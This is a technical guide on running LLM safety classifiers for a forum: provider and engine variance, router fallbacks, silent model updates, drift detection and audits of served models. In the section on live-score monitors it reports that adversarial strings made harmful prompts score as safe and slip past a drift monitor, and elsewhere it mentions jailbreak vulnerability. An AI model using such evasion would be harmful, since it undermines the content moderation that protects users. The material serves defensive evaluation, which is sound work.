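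Pinning the provider fixes which company serves the model and, if the full endpoint name is used, which variant. Groq could still change its software or hardware, and in Suzuki's tests, labels varied even on endpoints reached without a router.

### Why endpoints with the same weights differ

Quantization is the best-known reason that the same model can behave differently across providers. OpenRouter lets users filter endpoints by precision, from 4 to 32 bits, with an "unknown" option for endpoints whose precision it can't identify. Lower precision doesn't always reduce average accuracy. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), written for OpenRouter, reports that DeepInfra was the only provider to run DeepSeek 3.1 at 4 bits and still scored competitively. But two providers with similar benchmark scores could still give a forum different verdicts on the same posts.

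The inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates text, can matter as much. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five popular engines and compared the results with those from a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers. They kept the weights, 16-bit precision, prompt template and graphics processor the same, set the temperature to 0 and processed one request at a time. The largest gap was for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a reasoning model, on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

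| Engine | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% |
| vLLM | 78.32% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% |
| SGLang | 78.24% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% |
| Ollama | 61.87% |

The best and worst results are 16.6 points apart, but four of the six programs are within a quarter of a point of each other. Much of the gap came from defaults that a user can correct. Ollama added a start-of-text marker even when the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged, and removing the marker raised accuracy by 7.35 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words, and turning that off raised accuracy by 11.67 points. The two gains overlap, so they can't be added. LMDeploy inserted the same kind of marker, and removing it raised accuracy by 4.70 points.

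A safety classifier could be sensitive to the same defaults. Its prompt may already contain "safe" and "unsafe" several times, and a repetition penalty that counts those uses could affect which label the model writes. Nobody has tested this on gpt-oss-safeguard, but a forum that hosts its own copy can easily check the setting.

Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults. Caching the start of a prompt makes an engine process the prompt in pieces, which changes the order of additions and hence the rounding. In one case, switching the cache off changed accuracy on GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, by 3.54 points, or seven questions. A forum that caches its policy to save money should therefore test its classifier with the cache on. Engines also differed when two tokens had exactly the same score, as the reference program always picked the one with the lower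 ID, while LMDeploy picked arbitrarily.

The difference in accuracy also understated how often answers changed. With the DeepSeek model, Ollama's answers differed from the reference on 27% of GSM8K questions, but its accuracy differed by less than 17 points. In a separate safety test, the same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points between engines. That test measured whether jailbreaks could get the model to produce harmful answers, so its results aren't error rates for classifying text.

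The 16.6-point gap shows that identical weights guarantee very little if the software around them is unknown. It isn't an estimate of how far two hosted endpoints differ, because Pape and colleagues tested engines on their own machine, and a commercial provider may already have corrected the defaults that did the most damage.

Length limits are another cause. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b accepts about 131,000 tokens, according to OpenRouter, so a policy of a few hundred tokens should fit on any endpoint that offers the full length. The cap on output tokens is more likely to cause trouble, especially if a provider ignores a request for low reasoning effort, because the model then reasons for longer and may hit the cap more often.

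### Filters that block the text to be judged

Some providers screen requests before the model sees them. This affects moderation teams more than most customers, because they deliberately send the kind of text that such filters are meant to block. Google's interface blocked some posts this way in the Bluesky study. Two providers could therefore return different results from identical models if only one of them filters its input.

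If the router treats the block as a failed request, it may send the comment to the next provider, and the forum receives a normal verdict with no sign of the refusal. Verdicts on ordinary comments would then come from the first provider, and those on the most explicit comments from the second.

OpenRouter lets callers list backup models, and it switches to the next one for several reasons, including a refusal due to content moderation. A forum with such a list could have gpt-oss-safeguard judge its harmless comments and a different model judge its worst. If the forum logged only the model it requested, the log would name the wrong model for the comments whose removal users are most likely to contest.

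The forum should therefore not list a backup model for classification, and should record blocked requests separately from "safe", "unsafe" and malformed answers. Before choosing a provider, it can send each candidate a few hundred of the worst comments from its archive and count the blocks. A random sample won't reveal the problem, because it contains too few comments that a filter would block.

### One hundred labels for each sentence

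The most direct evidence on routers comes from political science. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested the common advice to use an open-weight model at temperature 0. They used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times each. The test covered eight models and 33 hosting providers. It produced about a million labels, including those from five more set-ups on their own hardware.

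None of the eight models was fully repeatable through the router. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences got the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels at temperature 0 never changed.

Unanimity over 100 runs is a strict standard, so even the 26% figure doesn't mean that labels changed on most individual runs.

Higton and colleagues also found that, for five of the eight models, most of the variation came from individual providers giving different labels to the same sentence, rather than from switching providers.

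The law of total variance shows what such a split means. Take one item and two possible labels, coded as 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". Let $w_j$ be the share of requests that go to provider $j$, $p_j$ the chance that this provider returns "unsafe", and $\bar p = \sum_j w_j p_j$ the overall chance. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(1-p_j)}_{\text{within providers}} + \underbrace{\sum_j w_j\,(p_j-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between providers}}.$$

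Pinning the provider removes only the variance between providers. That is all of the variance if one provider always returns "unsafe" and the other always returns "safe", and none of it if both return "unsafe" half the time.

Verdicts can vary both within and between providers. Suppose two providers each get half the requests, and the first returns "unsafe" 90% of the time and the second 60%. The overall chance of an "unsafe" verdict is 75%, and the total variance is 0.1875. Of this, 0.165 is within providers and 0.0225 is between them, so 88% of the variance is within providers even though their rates differ by 30 percentage points.

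Higton and colleagues found that two runs disagree 37.5% of the time with default routing, 18% with the first provider pinned and 48% with the second pinned. Pinning removes the variance between providers, but a forum that pins an unstable provider can still end up worse off. This is a reason to test each provider separately before pinning one.

Variation within a provider can have several causes, including batching, machines with different hardware or software behind one endpoint, and providers that ignore the temperature setting. Labels can also vary under load on hardware you own, as Suzuki's test without batch invariance showed.

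The percentages may not apply to safety classification. Many manifesto sentences have no obvious ideology, whereas most comments on a football forum are plainly harmless. A larger share of the forum's items might therefore be stable, with similar instability among the borderline comments. Nobody has run the same experiment on safety verdicts.

### A dispute over unpinned research

Failing to fix the provider has undermined published research. In 2025, Arun Jose reported that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 sometimes produce reasoning that people can't follow. In April 2026, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist found that how legible R1's reasoning was, and how capable the model was, differed drastically between providers, even when the providers appeared to use the same 8-bit precision. Jose accepted that poor hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper didn't properly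 support some of its claims.

A router can also divide requests unevenly between providers. In Nostalgebraist's logs of one run of a science test with the model QwQ-32B, 90% of requests went to Nebius and 10% to DeepInfra. In another run with the same configuration, 85% went to DeepInfra and 15% to Nebius. Anyone who had changed a prompt between those runs could have mistaken the switch of provider for an effect of the new prompt.

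In July 2026, another researcher used the case to warn colleagues about unpinned requests, and added two audits done mostly by Anthropic's model Claude, one of research code and one of what providers disclose. Tim Hua, also a safety researcher, agreed with the advice to pin but objected to the audits. The code audit had counted a mathematics benchmark as AI safety research. The disclosure audit had marked Anthropic down for not promising to keep the weights behind a model ID fixed, although Anthropic's documentation says it does not update them. The author corrected parts of the text, and Hua withdrew his vote against it.

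Hua had also offered to bet, at 100 to 1, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon would not degrade or swap a model, barring unexpected problems. One reply described a prompt that Claude always answered correctly through Amazon Bedrock but only about 70% of the time through Anthropic's own service. Someone who repeated the test found stray words in Claude Opus 4.6's answers when requests reached Anthropic through OpenRouter, but not when they went to Anthropic directly. Hua answered that he had meant deliberate, unannounced changes, and conceded that a user may not care about the reason for a change.

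These tests were informal and used few prompts, and nobody established the cause. The last one still suggests that a request pinned to a provider through a router may not behave like a direct request to the same company, so a forum that pins a provider should test the route it will use in production.

The participants largely agreed that researchers should pin the provider and record which one answered. For work that must be reproducible, the author preferred hardware that the researcher controls, and accepted a correction that rented machines are sufficient.

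### Routing by quality

A router could instead measure which providers run a model well and send requests only to those. OpenRouter introduced such a service, Exacto, in October 2025. OpenRouter checks whether each tool call is valid JSON, names an existing tool and has correctly structured arguments. Clark explains that Exacto includes providers with high accuracy on these checks and a normal rate of tool use, and leaves out those that customers often exclude for tool calls.

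This is better evidence than price or speed, since it comes from billions of real calls. Clark also found that providers differed more in their tool calls than standard benchmarks suggested. But the checks concern only form, so if a provider returned a tool call with valid JSON that labeled a threat "safe", Exacto would count it as a success. Clark warns against reading the selection as a broader judgment of provider quality. The launch list included the ordinary gpt-oss-120b but neither version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

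A provider's quality also changes over time. Six days after the release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Artificial Analysis measured large differences between its providers on one benchmark. By September the gap had narrowed considerably, which Clark attributes to providers refining their software. This is a reason to wait a few weeks before testing the providers of a new model. The providers in a quality-based pool will also change, so a forum that uses one still needs to log the provider for each comment.

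The forum can compare the providers' quality itself, using the labelled sample it used to choose the model. Running 1,000 comments ten times on both Groq and Bedrock would cost about $2.20 at the listed prices. Those runs are enough to compare the two on recall, specificity and flip rate, and to list the comments on which they usually disagree. The forum can then pin whichever endpoint does better on its own content.

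### What pinning costs in availability

OpenRouter listed Groq's uptime for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as 99.63% on 18 November and 81.30% on 20 November. If uptime is roughly the chance that a request succeeds, a forum pinned to Groq would have missed verdicts on 37 of every 10,000 comments on the first date and 1,870 on the second. Default routing would have sent most of those comments to Bedrock.

A forum can keep most of that protection without letting the router choose freely. It can list Groq first and Bedrock second in `order`, and set `allow_fallbacks` to false to exclude any other provider. If the two providers fail independently at their 20 November rates, about 13 comments in 10,000 would get no answer from either.

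The drawback is that Bedrock would classify nearly a fifth of the comments on a day like that. If the two endpoints disagree on 3% of comments, about 0.6% of all comments would get a different verdict from the one Groq would have given. The forum can limit the damage by logging which comments went to Bedrock and rechecking those near the threshold with Groq once it recovers.

Whether a fallback is worth having depends on how long the comment can wait. A live chat needs a verdict within seconds, so a tested second provider is usually better than no verdict. An ordinary forum could hold a comment for a few minutes and retry Groq. Research, appeals and rechecks of old posts can wait for hours. In those cases a fallback has little benefit and mixes two services in one set of results. For published results obtained through a router, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the routing policy, the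 provider that answered each request and whether fallbacks were on.

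## Handling new versions and retirements

A forum that has pinned one provider still depends on what that provider runs under the model's name. The provider can put a newer model behind the name, change the software around the model, or withdraw the model. It doesn't always announce these changes, and the forum may first notice one when moderators reverse more removals than usual.

### What snapshot names and aliases guarantee

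OpenAI's moderation endpoint accepts both a snapshot name, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, and an alias, `omni-moderation-latest`. A request for the snapshot should reach the same model for as long as OpenAI offers it. The alias will keep working, but the model behind it can change at any time. A forum that relies on a score threshold should use the snapshot name, because it chose that threshold for a particular model.

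The word "latest" in a model's name can mislead. In summer 2025, OpenAI offered an old text-only model under the name `text-moderation-latest`. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent it texts for which earlier researchers had recorded the endpoint's output. The results matched, which dated the model to July 2024. Any customer who keeps old requests and raw answers can run the same check.

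A name without a date isn't always an alias, either. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the date from its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation, although each name still refers to a fixed snapshot. The forum has to read the provider's documentation to know which kind of name it is using.

The model behind an alias can change often. DeepSeek has offered `deepseek-chat` continuously since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months, about one every two months. A platform that tested `deepseek-chat` as a classifier in spring could have been using a different model by summer without changing its code. DeepSeek listed these releases in its public notes, so a customer who read them could have rerun the tests each time.

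Retirement can cause the same problem. Groq, one of the hosts of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, has automatically redirected requests for some older Llama models to newer variants. After such a redirect, the forum would receive verdicts from a model it never tested. An error message would be safer, because somebody would notice it. The forum should find out before the retirement date whether to expect a redirect or an error.

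Even a true snapshot keeps only the model unchanged. Its verdicts can still vary within a day, and the provider can change the filters, hidden instructions or numerical settings used with it.

### What developers and hosts disclose

Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent unless the provider discloses it and ties it to a named version and date. To measure how well outsiders can follow changes, they built the Silent Updates Scorecard and applied its 29 questions to the APIs of nine developers. They also asked four further questions about seven hosting companies. They answered the questions using public documents and ordinary API access.

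| What the developer does | Developers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Uses versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot name that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated for safety | 1 |
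| Lets an outsider tie an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many changelogs describe behaviour changes in existing models, giving the number as four of nine and the score as three of nine in the same sentence. Either way, most of the changelogs cover new launches and prices better than they cover changes to a model that customers already use.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 illustrates the zero in the last row. It gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and it doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced the results. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to identifying the snapshot. It states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest values from several internal versions. Customers also have no public way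 to confirm that Anthropic's servers are running the snapshot in the report, which is a separate problem that needs its own tests.

Together AI is the only host in the sample that discloses quantization for each model. It serves gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, for example, while Groq doesn't publish the precision it uses for the same weights. Replicate gives each deployment a content hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents, and keeps older versions available. A forum that logged the hash in March could request the same version for an appeal in June. The forum would still have to trust Replicate to run the version the hash identifies, but no other company in the sample identifies versions as precisely.

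Hosts can also retire a model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, whereas Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A customer who needs more time can move to the host that retires the model later, but should first compare the two endpoints because they may differ.

One author assigned all the scores, and the other checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently. The Scorecard measures only what developers disclose, so a zero doesn't mean that a developer changes its models in secret. OpenAI had the highest total, 23 out of 37 points, and Meta had the lowest, 8, but parts of Meta's API were open only to selected users during the study. None of these totals rates a company's moderation endpoint separately.

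The researchers also found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms, either directly or through clauses about competing products. Cohere and Together AI mention benchmarking explicitly. A forum that plans to publish a comparison of two versions should read its contract first.

### Has moderation changed without an announcement?

Dai and colleagues looked for such changes in the summer of 2025. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics and kept their text fixed. They sent the pages to `omni-moderation-latest` every week. Every two weeks, they also asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page and counted how often the models refused. Only the `omni-moderation-latest` results bear directly on safety classifiers, because refusing to repeat a text is not the same as judging it unsafe.

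The endpoint was also the steadiest of the systems. It flagged about 2.4% of pages (about 75) on an average date, and the researchers report that its behaviour stayed constant between public updates, while all the chat models changed. Yet their table of inconsistent responses lists 92 pages (2.95%) for the endpoint, more than it flagged on an average date, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the 92 include differences between the current model and the older text-only one, whose results they had included under July 2024.

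Sending the same page many times helps to interpret a sudden change in a chat model's refusals. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from none to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% a week later. The category is small, and GPT-5's rise came from only two pages, so Dai and colleagues sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular monitoring had recorded no refusals for that page.

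If a model refuses a page 75% of the time, two single runs will disagree 37.5% of the time even when nothing has changed. The researchers conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase, and the 100 repeats show that the high refusal rate in September was real. But they hadn't repeated the pages before the increase, so they had no earlier rate to compare it with. A forum can avoid this by running its test items many times when it adopts a model, because it may not be able to run that version later.

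Dai and colleagues speculate that news events, such as a Texas bill on abortion medication, influenced some of the changes. The timing fits, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a policy decision or an ordinary software update.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A provider can also change a model's behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in its serving software that overlapped in August and September 2025.

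From 5 August, Anthropic's routing sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon Bedrock, the share never exceeded 0.18%. The router tended to keep a user on the same server, so some customers got many poor answers while others got none.

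Two more faults followed in late August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other could exclude the most probable token when the model chose its next word. Anthropic confirmed that the second fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected some other models. It had found a related problem in December 2024, when its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0.

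This kind of fault could be particularly harmful to a classifier. Ordinary rounding errors change a verdict only when two labels are almost tied, but if the server discards the top token, a model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 99% could still answer "safe". Anthropic's report covers general use of Claude and gives no error rates for classification, so readers can't tell from it how many verdicts changed.

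Customers began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late in the month. The company says its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that returns only a single label has no room to do that. Anthropic was still adding a model to the list of those affected on 12 September, according to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident.

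Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. This is the company's own account, but it is unusually detailed and gives dates that customers can compare with their records. Pinning a snapshot would not have helped customers, because the faults were in the software around the model.

### The Perspective API

The clearest past example of a safety scorer that changed is the Perspective API, which rates how toxic a comment is. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, runs it, and for years researchers used it to compare how much toxic text different language models produce. Jigsaw retrained the underlying model from time to time, so the same comment could get a different score later.

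Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how this affected published results. They rescored the outputs of the language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark from Stanford, with the API's newer version, and the models' ranking changed. A researcher who compared new scores with old ones copied from an earlier paper could therefore have reported an improvement that came only from the retraining. Rescoring every text at the same time with the same version avoids this problem.

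Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and won't offer direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It handled requests for access and larger quotas only until February 2026. A platform that still uses Perspective should score its labelled sample and a stretch of recent comments before the end of the year, and save the raw scores, because it will need them to compare a replacement with Perspective.

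If Groq drops gpt-oss-safeguard, a forum that uses the model can move to another host or run the published weights itself. It can then use its stored verdicts to check how closely the new setup matches the old one.

### Comparing an old version with a new one

Even small updates can shift a model's judgments. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, 2025) asked three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate how harmful claims could be to particular groups. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the average rating of claims about Black Americans under the neutral prompt shifted by 1.21 points. The average for harmless control statements, such as "A circle is round", also shifted, by 0.55 points. These models are long out of date and the task was to rate claims for fact-checkers, but the shift on the control statements is a reason to include obvious cases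 in a test as well as difficult ones.

The forum can compare two versions as follows while both are available.

1. Take the labelled sample and send identical requests to both snapshots, through the same provider and on the same days. Keep the old threshold for now.
2. Run each version at least twice, to measure how many verdicts change without an update.
3. Count the items that the new version gets newly wrong and those it gets newly right. Count them separately for unsafe and safe items.
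4. Apply McNemar's test to each pair of counts.
5. Choose a new threshold on half of the sample, then repeat the comparison on the other half.
6. Run the new version silently on live comments for a week or two, without acting on its verdicts, before switching.

McNemar's test checks whether one version is more accurate than the other on the same items. It ignores the items on which both are right or both are wrong. If $b$ items are newly wrong and $c$ are newly right, the statistic is

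$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

If the two versions were equally accurate, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time.

Suppose the forum tests both versions on 5,000 comments. The new version misjudges 110 that the old one got right, and correctly judges 130 that the old one got wrong. Accuracy rises by 20 comments, or 0.4 percentage points. McNemar's statistic is (130 − 110)²/(130 + 110), or 1.67, so chance could easily explain the difference. A 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −0.2 to +1.0 points. Yet 240 verdicts, or 4.8% of the total, have changed. At that rate, the update would change 48,000 verdicts in a million comments.

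The total can also hide a serious change. Suppose that 350 of the 5,000 comments are unsafe and the counts divide like this:

| | Unsafe (350) | Safe (4,650) | All (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly wrong | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Newly right | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| McNemar statistic | 18.0 | 13.2 | 1.7 |

The new version misses 30 more unsafe comments overall, which lowers recall by 8.6 points. It wrongly flags 50 fewer safe ones, which raises specificity by 1.1 points. Both changes are far too large to be due to chance, but they nearly cancel out in accuracy. On a million comments from the same mix, the forum would miss another 6,000 unsafe comments and avoid 10,000 false flags. If the forum considers a miss nine times as bad as a false flag, this update makes its moderation considerably worse at the old threshold.

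Changing the threshold may restore the old performance. If the new version tends to give lower scores, the forum can lower its threshold until recall returns to its old level, then count how many safe comments it flags. If matching the old recall produces more false flags than before, the forum has good reason to keep the old snapshot for as long as possible. With a classifier that returns only labels, the forum can only revise the written policy or choose another model.

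Labelling is the expensive part, but McNemar's test needs labels only for the 240 comments on which the two versions differ. When the versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong, and the test doesn't use those items. By labelling only the disputed comments, the forum could compare the versions on a much larger set. It would need an estimate of the total number of unsafe comments in that set to turn the counts into recall. The moderators who label the disputed comments shouldn't know which version gave which verdict.

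Some of the 240 changes would have happened without an update. Suppose the old version returns "unsafe" for a comment with probability $p$ and the new version with probability $q$. The chance that they disagree is $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average disagreement of each version with itself leaves

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2.$$

If two runs of the old version differ on 2.0% of comments, two runs of the new one differ on 1.6%, and the versions differ from each other on 4.8%, the excess is 4.8% minus the average of the first two rates (1.8%), or 3.0 percentage points. The excess comes from the update, and the rest is ordinary variation between runs. The excess is zero only if the probability of flagging each comment stays the same.

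The forum also needs a rule for appeals made after the switch against the old version's verdicts. For example, a user may appeal in June over a comment that the old version removed in March but the new version would have allowed. The simplest rule is to let a moderator decide, using the policy that applied in March. The new version's verdict would be weak evidence of whether the original one was right.

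### Telling a changed model from changed traffic

Suppose the forum flagged 6% of comments in March and 9% in April. The provider may have changed the model, or users may have been ruder because the season was ending. The forum can find out by sending the same set of test comments, called a probe set, to the endpoint every day. The probes don't change, so a lasting change in their verdicts must come from the service or the forum's own software.

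| Probe verdicts | Live flag rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No change large enough to see |
| Same | Different | The comments changed |
| Different | Same | The service changed, with little net effect on live comments |
| Different | Different | The service changed, and the comments may have too |

In the last case, the forum can separate the two effects by sending a random sample of its March comments to the service again. Let $R(\text{service}, \text{comments})$ be the flag rate. Then

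$$\begin{aligned} R(\text{Apr}, \text{Apr}) - R(\text{Mar}, \text{Mar}) ={}& \big[R(\text{Apr}, \text{Mar}) - R(\text{Mar}, \text{Mar})\big] \\ &+ \big[R(\text{Apr}, \text{Apr}) - R(\text{Apr}, \text{Mar})\big]. \end{aligned}$$

If the April service flags 7% of the March comments, the change in the service accounts for one percentage point of the increase and the new comments account for the other two.

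The 1,000 random and 200 near-threshold comments from the repeat-run test make a good probe set, since the forum already knows how often their verdicts change. The forum should add some obvious cases, because a fault like Anthropic's dropped token could affect them as much. At $120 per million items, 1,200 calls a day cost about 14 cents.

The forum then has to decide how many changed verdicts are too many. If two runs normally disagree on 20 of the 1,000 random comments, the forum should look into a day with 40 changes but not one with 25. The forum should compare each day with the original runs as well as with the day before, because otherwise a model that drifts by a few verdicts a week might never cause an alarm.

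A probe set can miss a fault that affects few requests. At the 0.8% rate of Anthropic's routing fault in early August, about eight of the 1,000 random probes would have reached the wrong servers. Even if all eight verdicts had flipped, the total number of flips would have been hard to distinguish from a normal day's. At the 16% peak, about 160 probes would have been misrouted, and if a quarter of their verdicts had flipped, the total would have tripled from 20 to 60. That peak lasted only part of a day, so the forum should spread its probes over the day instead of sending them all at night.

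The probes also become outdated. A set written in March can't test how well the model handles slang that users invent in July. The forum should keep the original probes for comparison and add a new batch every few months as a separate set.

### What a monitor on live scores can detect

A forum whose classifier returns scores can also watch the scores of its live comments. A common method uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For every possible score $x$, let $F_{ref}(x)$ be the share of reference comments that score $x$ or less, and let $F_w(x)$ be the same share among the latest $w$ comments. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

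$$D = \max_x \left|F_w(x) - F_{ref}(x)\right|.$$

A test on a small window can detect only large changes. When the window and the reference each contain 100 comments, a gap has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level in a single test. With 5,000 comments in each, a gap of 0.027 is enough. A forum that checks after every comment runs thousands of overlapping tests, so using these limits would produce many false alarms.

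Leong therefore set the alarm level by running the monitor on 50 streams that contained no change and recording the highest value of $D$ in each. Four safety classifiers then judged streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as public jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised the alarm after the switch and did not raise it on a matching stream with no switch. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the switch.

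The change was easy for the monitor to detect because all the earlier prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. The classifiers stayed the same. The experiment shows that the monitor can detect a change in traffic, but it does not show whether the classifiers had become less accurate. A forum suddenly full of threats would set off the same alarm even if its classifier judged every threat correctly.

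Ordinary variety among harmless texts can also cause false alarms. When Leong mixed prompts from five sources, including programming questions and creative writing, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. A football forum would probably see a similar rise on match days. It should build its reference from several weeks of comments, and possibly keep separate references for match days and quiet days.

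The monitor can miss the most serious errors, which are harmful items scored as safe. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with added strings of characters that had made one classifier score them as safe. The monitor, which used that classifier's scores, failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. A harmful comment with a low score can't be distinguished from a harmless one by its score.

Gradual changes are also hard to detect. In a simulation with made-up scores, the monitor caught 80% of cases only when about a fifth of the traffic had changed. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, caught a change in 4% of the traffic, but only after about 930 prompts. Leong gave it the exact starting point of the change, which a real forum wouldn't know.

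The statistic also does not record which comment got which score. If an update raised the scores of 100 harmless comments and lowered those of 100 threats by the same amounts, $D$ could stay at zero. The probe set would reveal that update, because the forum compares each probe's new verdict with its earlier one.

gpt-oss-safeguard returns labels but no scores, so for this model $D$ is the difference between two flag rates. The forum can plot the daily flag rate instead and break it down by category of harm, since a rise in flagged insults might mask a fall in flagged threats in the overall rate.

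When an alarm goes off, the forum should run the probe set at once, before the provider has time to fix or reverse a change. If the verdicts differ from the stored answers, the forum can contact the provider with examples. If they match, moderators should label a few hundred recent comments, including some that the classifier passed, to find out whether it is handling the new traffic correctly.

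## Testing whether the provider serves the model it names

The forum can use daily probes to detect whether its endpoint has changed since March, but not to confirm that it was running gpt-oss-safeguard-20b then, because the stored answers came from the same provider. Checking that requires comparing the endpoint with a trusted copy of the model.

Researchers have built several tests since 2024 to check whether a provider serves the model it names. They developed the main ones on general-purpose models, so the error rates below may not apply to safety classifiers.

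### What the auditor compares

Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the trusted copy gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the endpoint. The auditor tests the hypothesis

$$H_0:\; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \text{ for the prompts in the test.}$$

The false-alarm rate is the chance that the test flags an endpoint that serves the model it names. Power is the chance that the test flags an endpoint that doesn't. A test that never flags anything has no false alarms but also no power, so neither figure is very informative alone.

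The auditor needs the reference weights and a set of prompts to send to both the endpoint and the reference model. Each prompt should be sent many times, because even an endpoint that serves the named model can answer the same prompt differently twice. The settings should also match as far as the auditor knows them. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum can download the weights and run them on a rented GPU.

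A closed model has no public weights, so customers can usually compare it only with its own earlier outputs. That reveals a change but doesn't establish which model was originally served. Resellers are an exception, since an auditor can compare a reseller's endpoint with the developer's own service. *KBF* (2026) reports that such a test detected all 155 substitutions in its evaluation and gave no false positives in 16 control comparisons. The auditor still has to trust that the developer serves the model it names.

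### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and the reference, collects several replies to each, and measures how far apart the two collections are. For a given prompt, the distance is

$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y_P, y_P')] + E[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,E[k(y_P, y_Q)],$$

where $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. The first two terms measure how alike replies from the same source are, and the last measures how alike replies from different sources are. If the sources are identical, the terms cancel on average.

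To test whether a distance is too large to be chance, the auditor can pool the replies, split them at random into two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a distance at least as large as the original, the auditor rejects $H_0$ at the 5% level.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantized and watermarked copies. It also detected every swap to a different model, except that it sometimes missed swaps within the Llama family.

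Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

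### The rank-based uniformity test

Asking the same question ten times is expensive and makes an audit easy to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a test that sends each question to the endpoint once and does the extra computation on the auditor's own machine.

1. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, the auditor gets one reply from the endpoint and 100 from the reference model.
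2. The reference model scores every reply. At each position, it ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely and notes the rank of the token in the reply. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
3. The auditor finds where the endpoint's reply falls among the 100 reference scores, as a number $r$ between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random.

If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it runs another model, the values bunch up. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the bunching. It sorts the $n$ values and compares the $i$-th smallest, $r_{(i)}$, with $u_i = (i - \tfrac{1}{2})/n$, where it would fall if the values were evenly spaced:

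$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_{(i)} - u_i\big)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

Zhu and colleagues test $H_0$ at the 5% significance level. When they ran the genuine model on a different type of GPU, the test rejected $H_0$ in 6% to 9% of trials.

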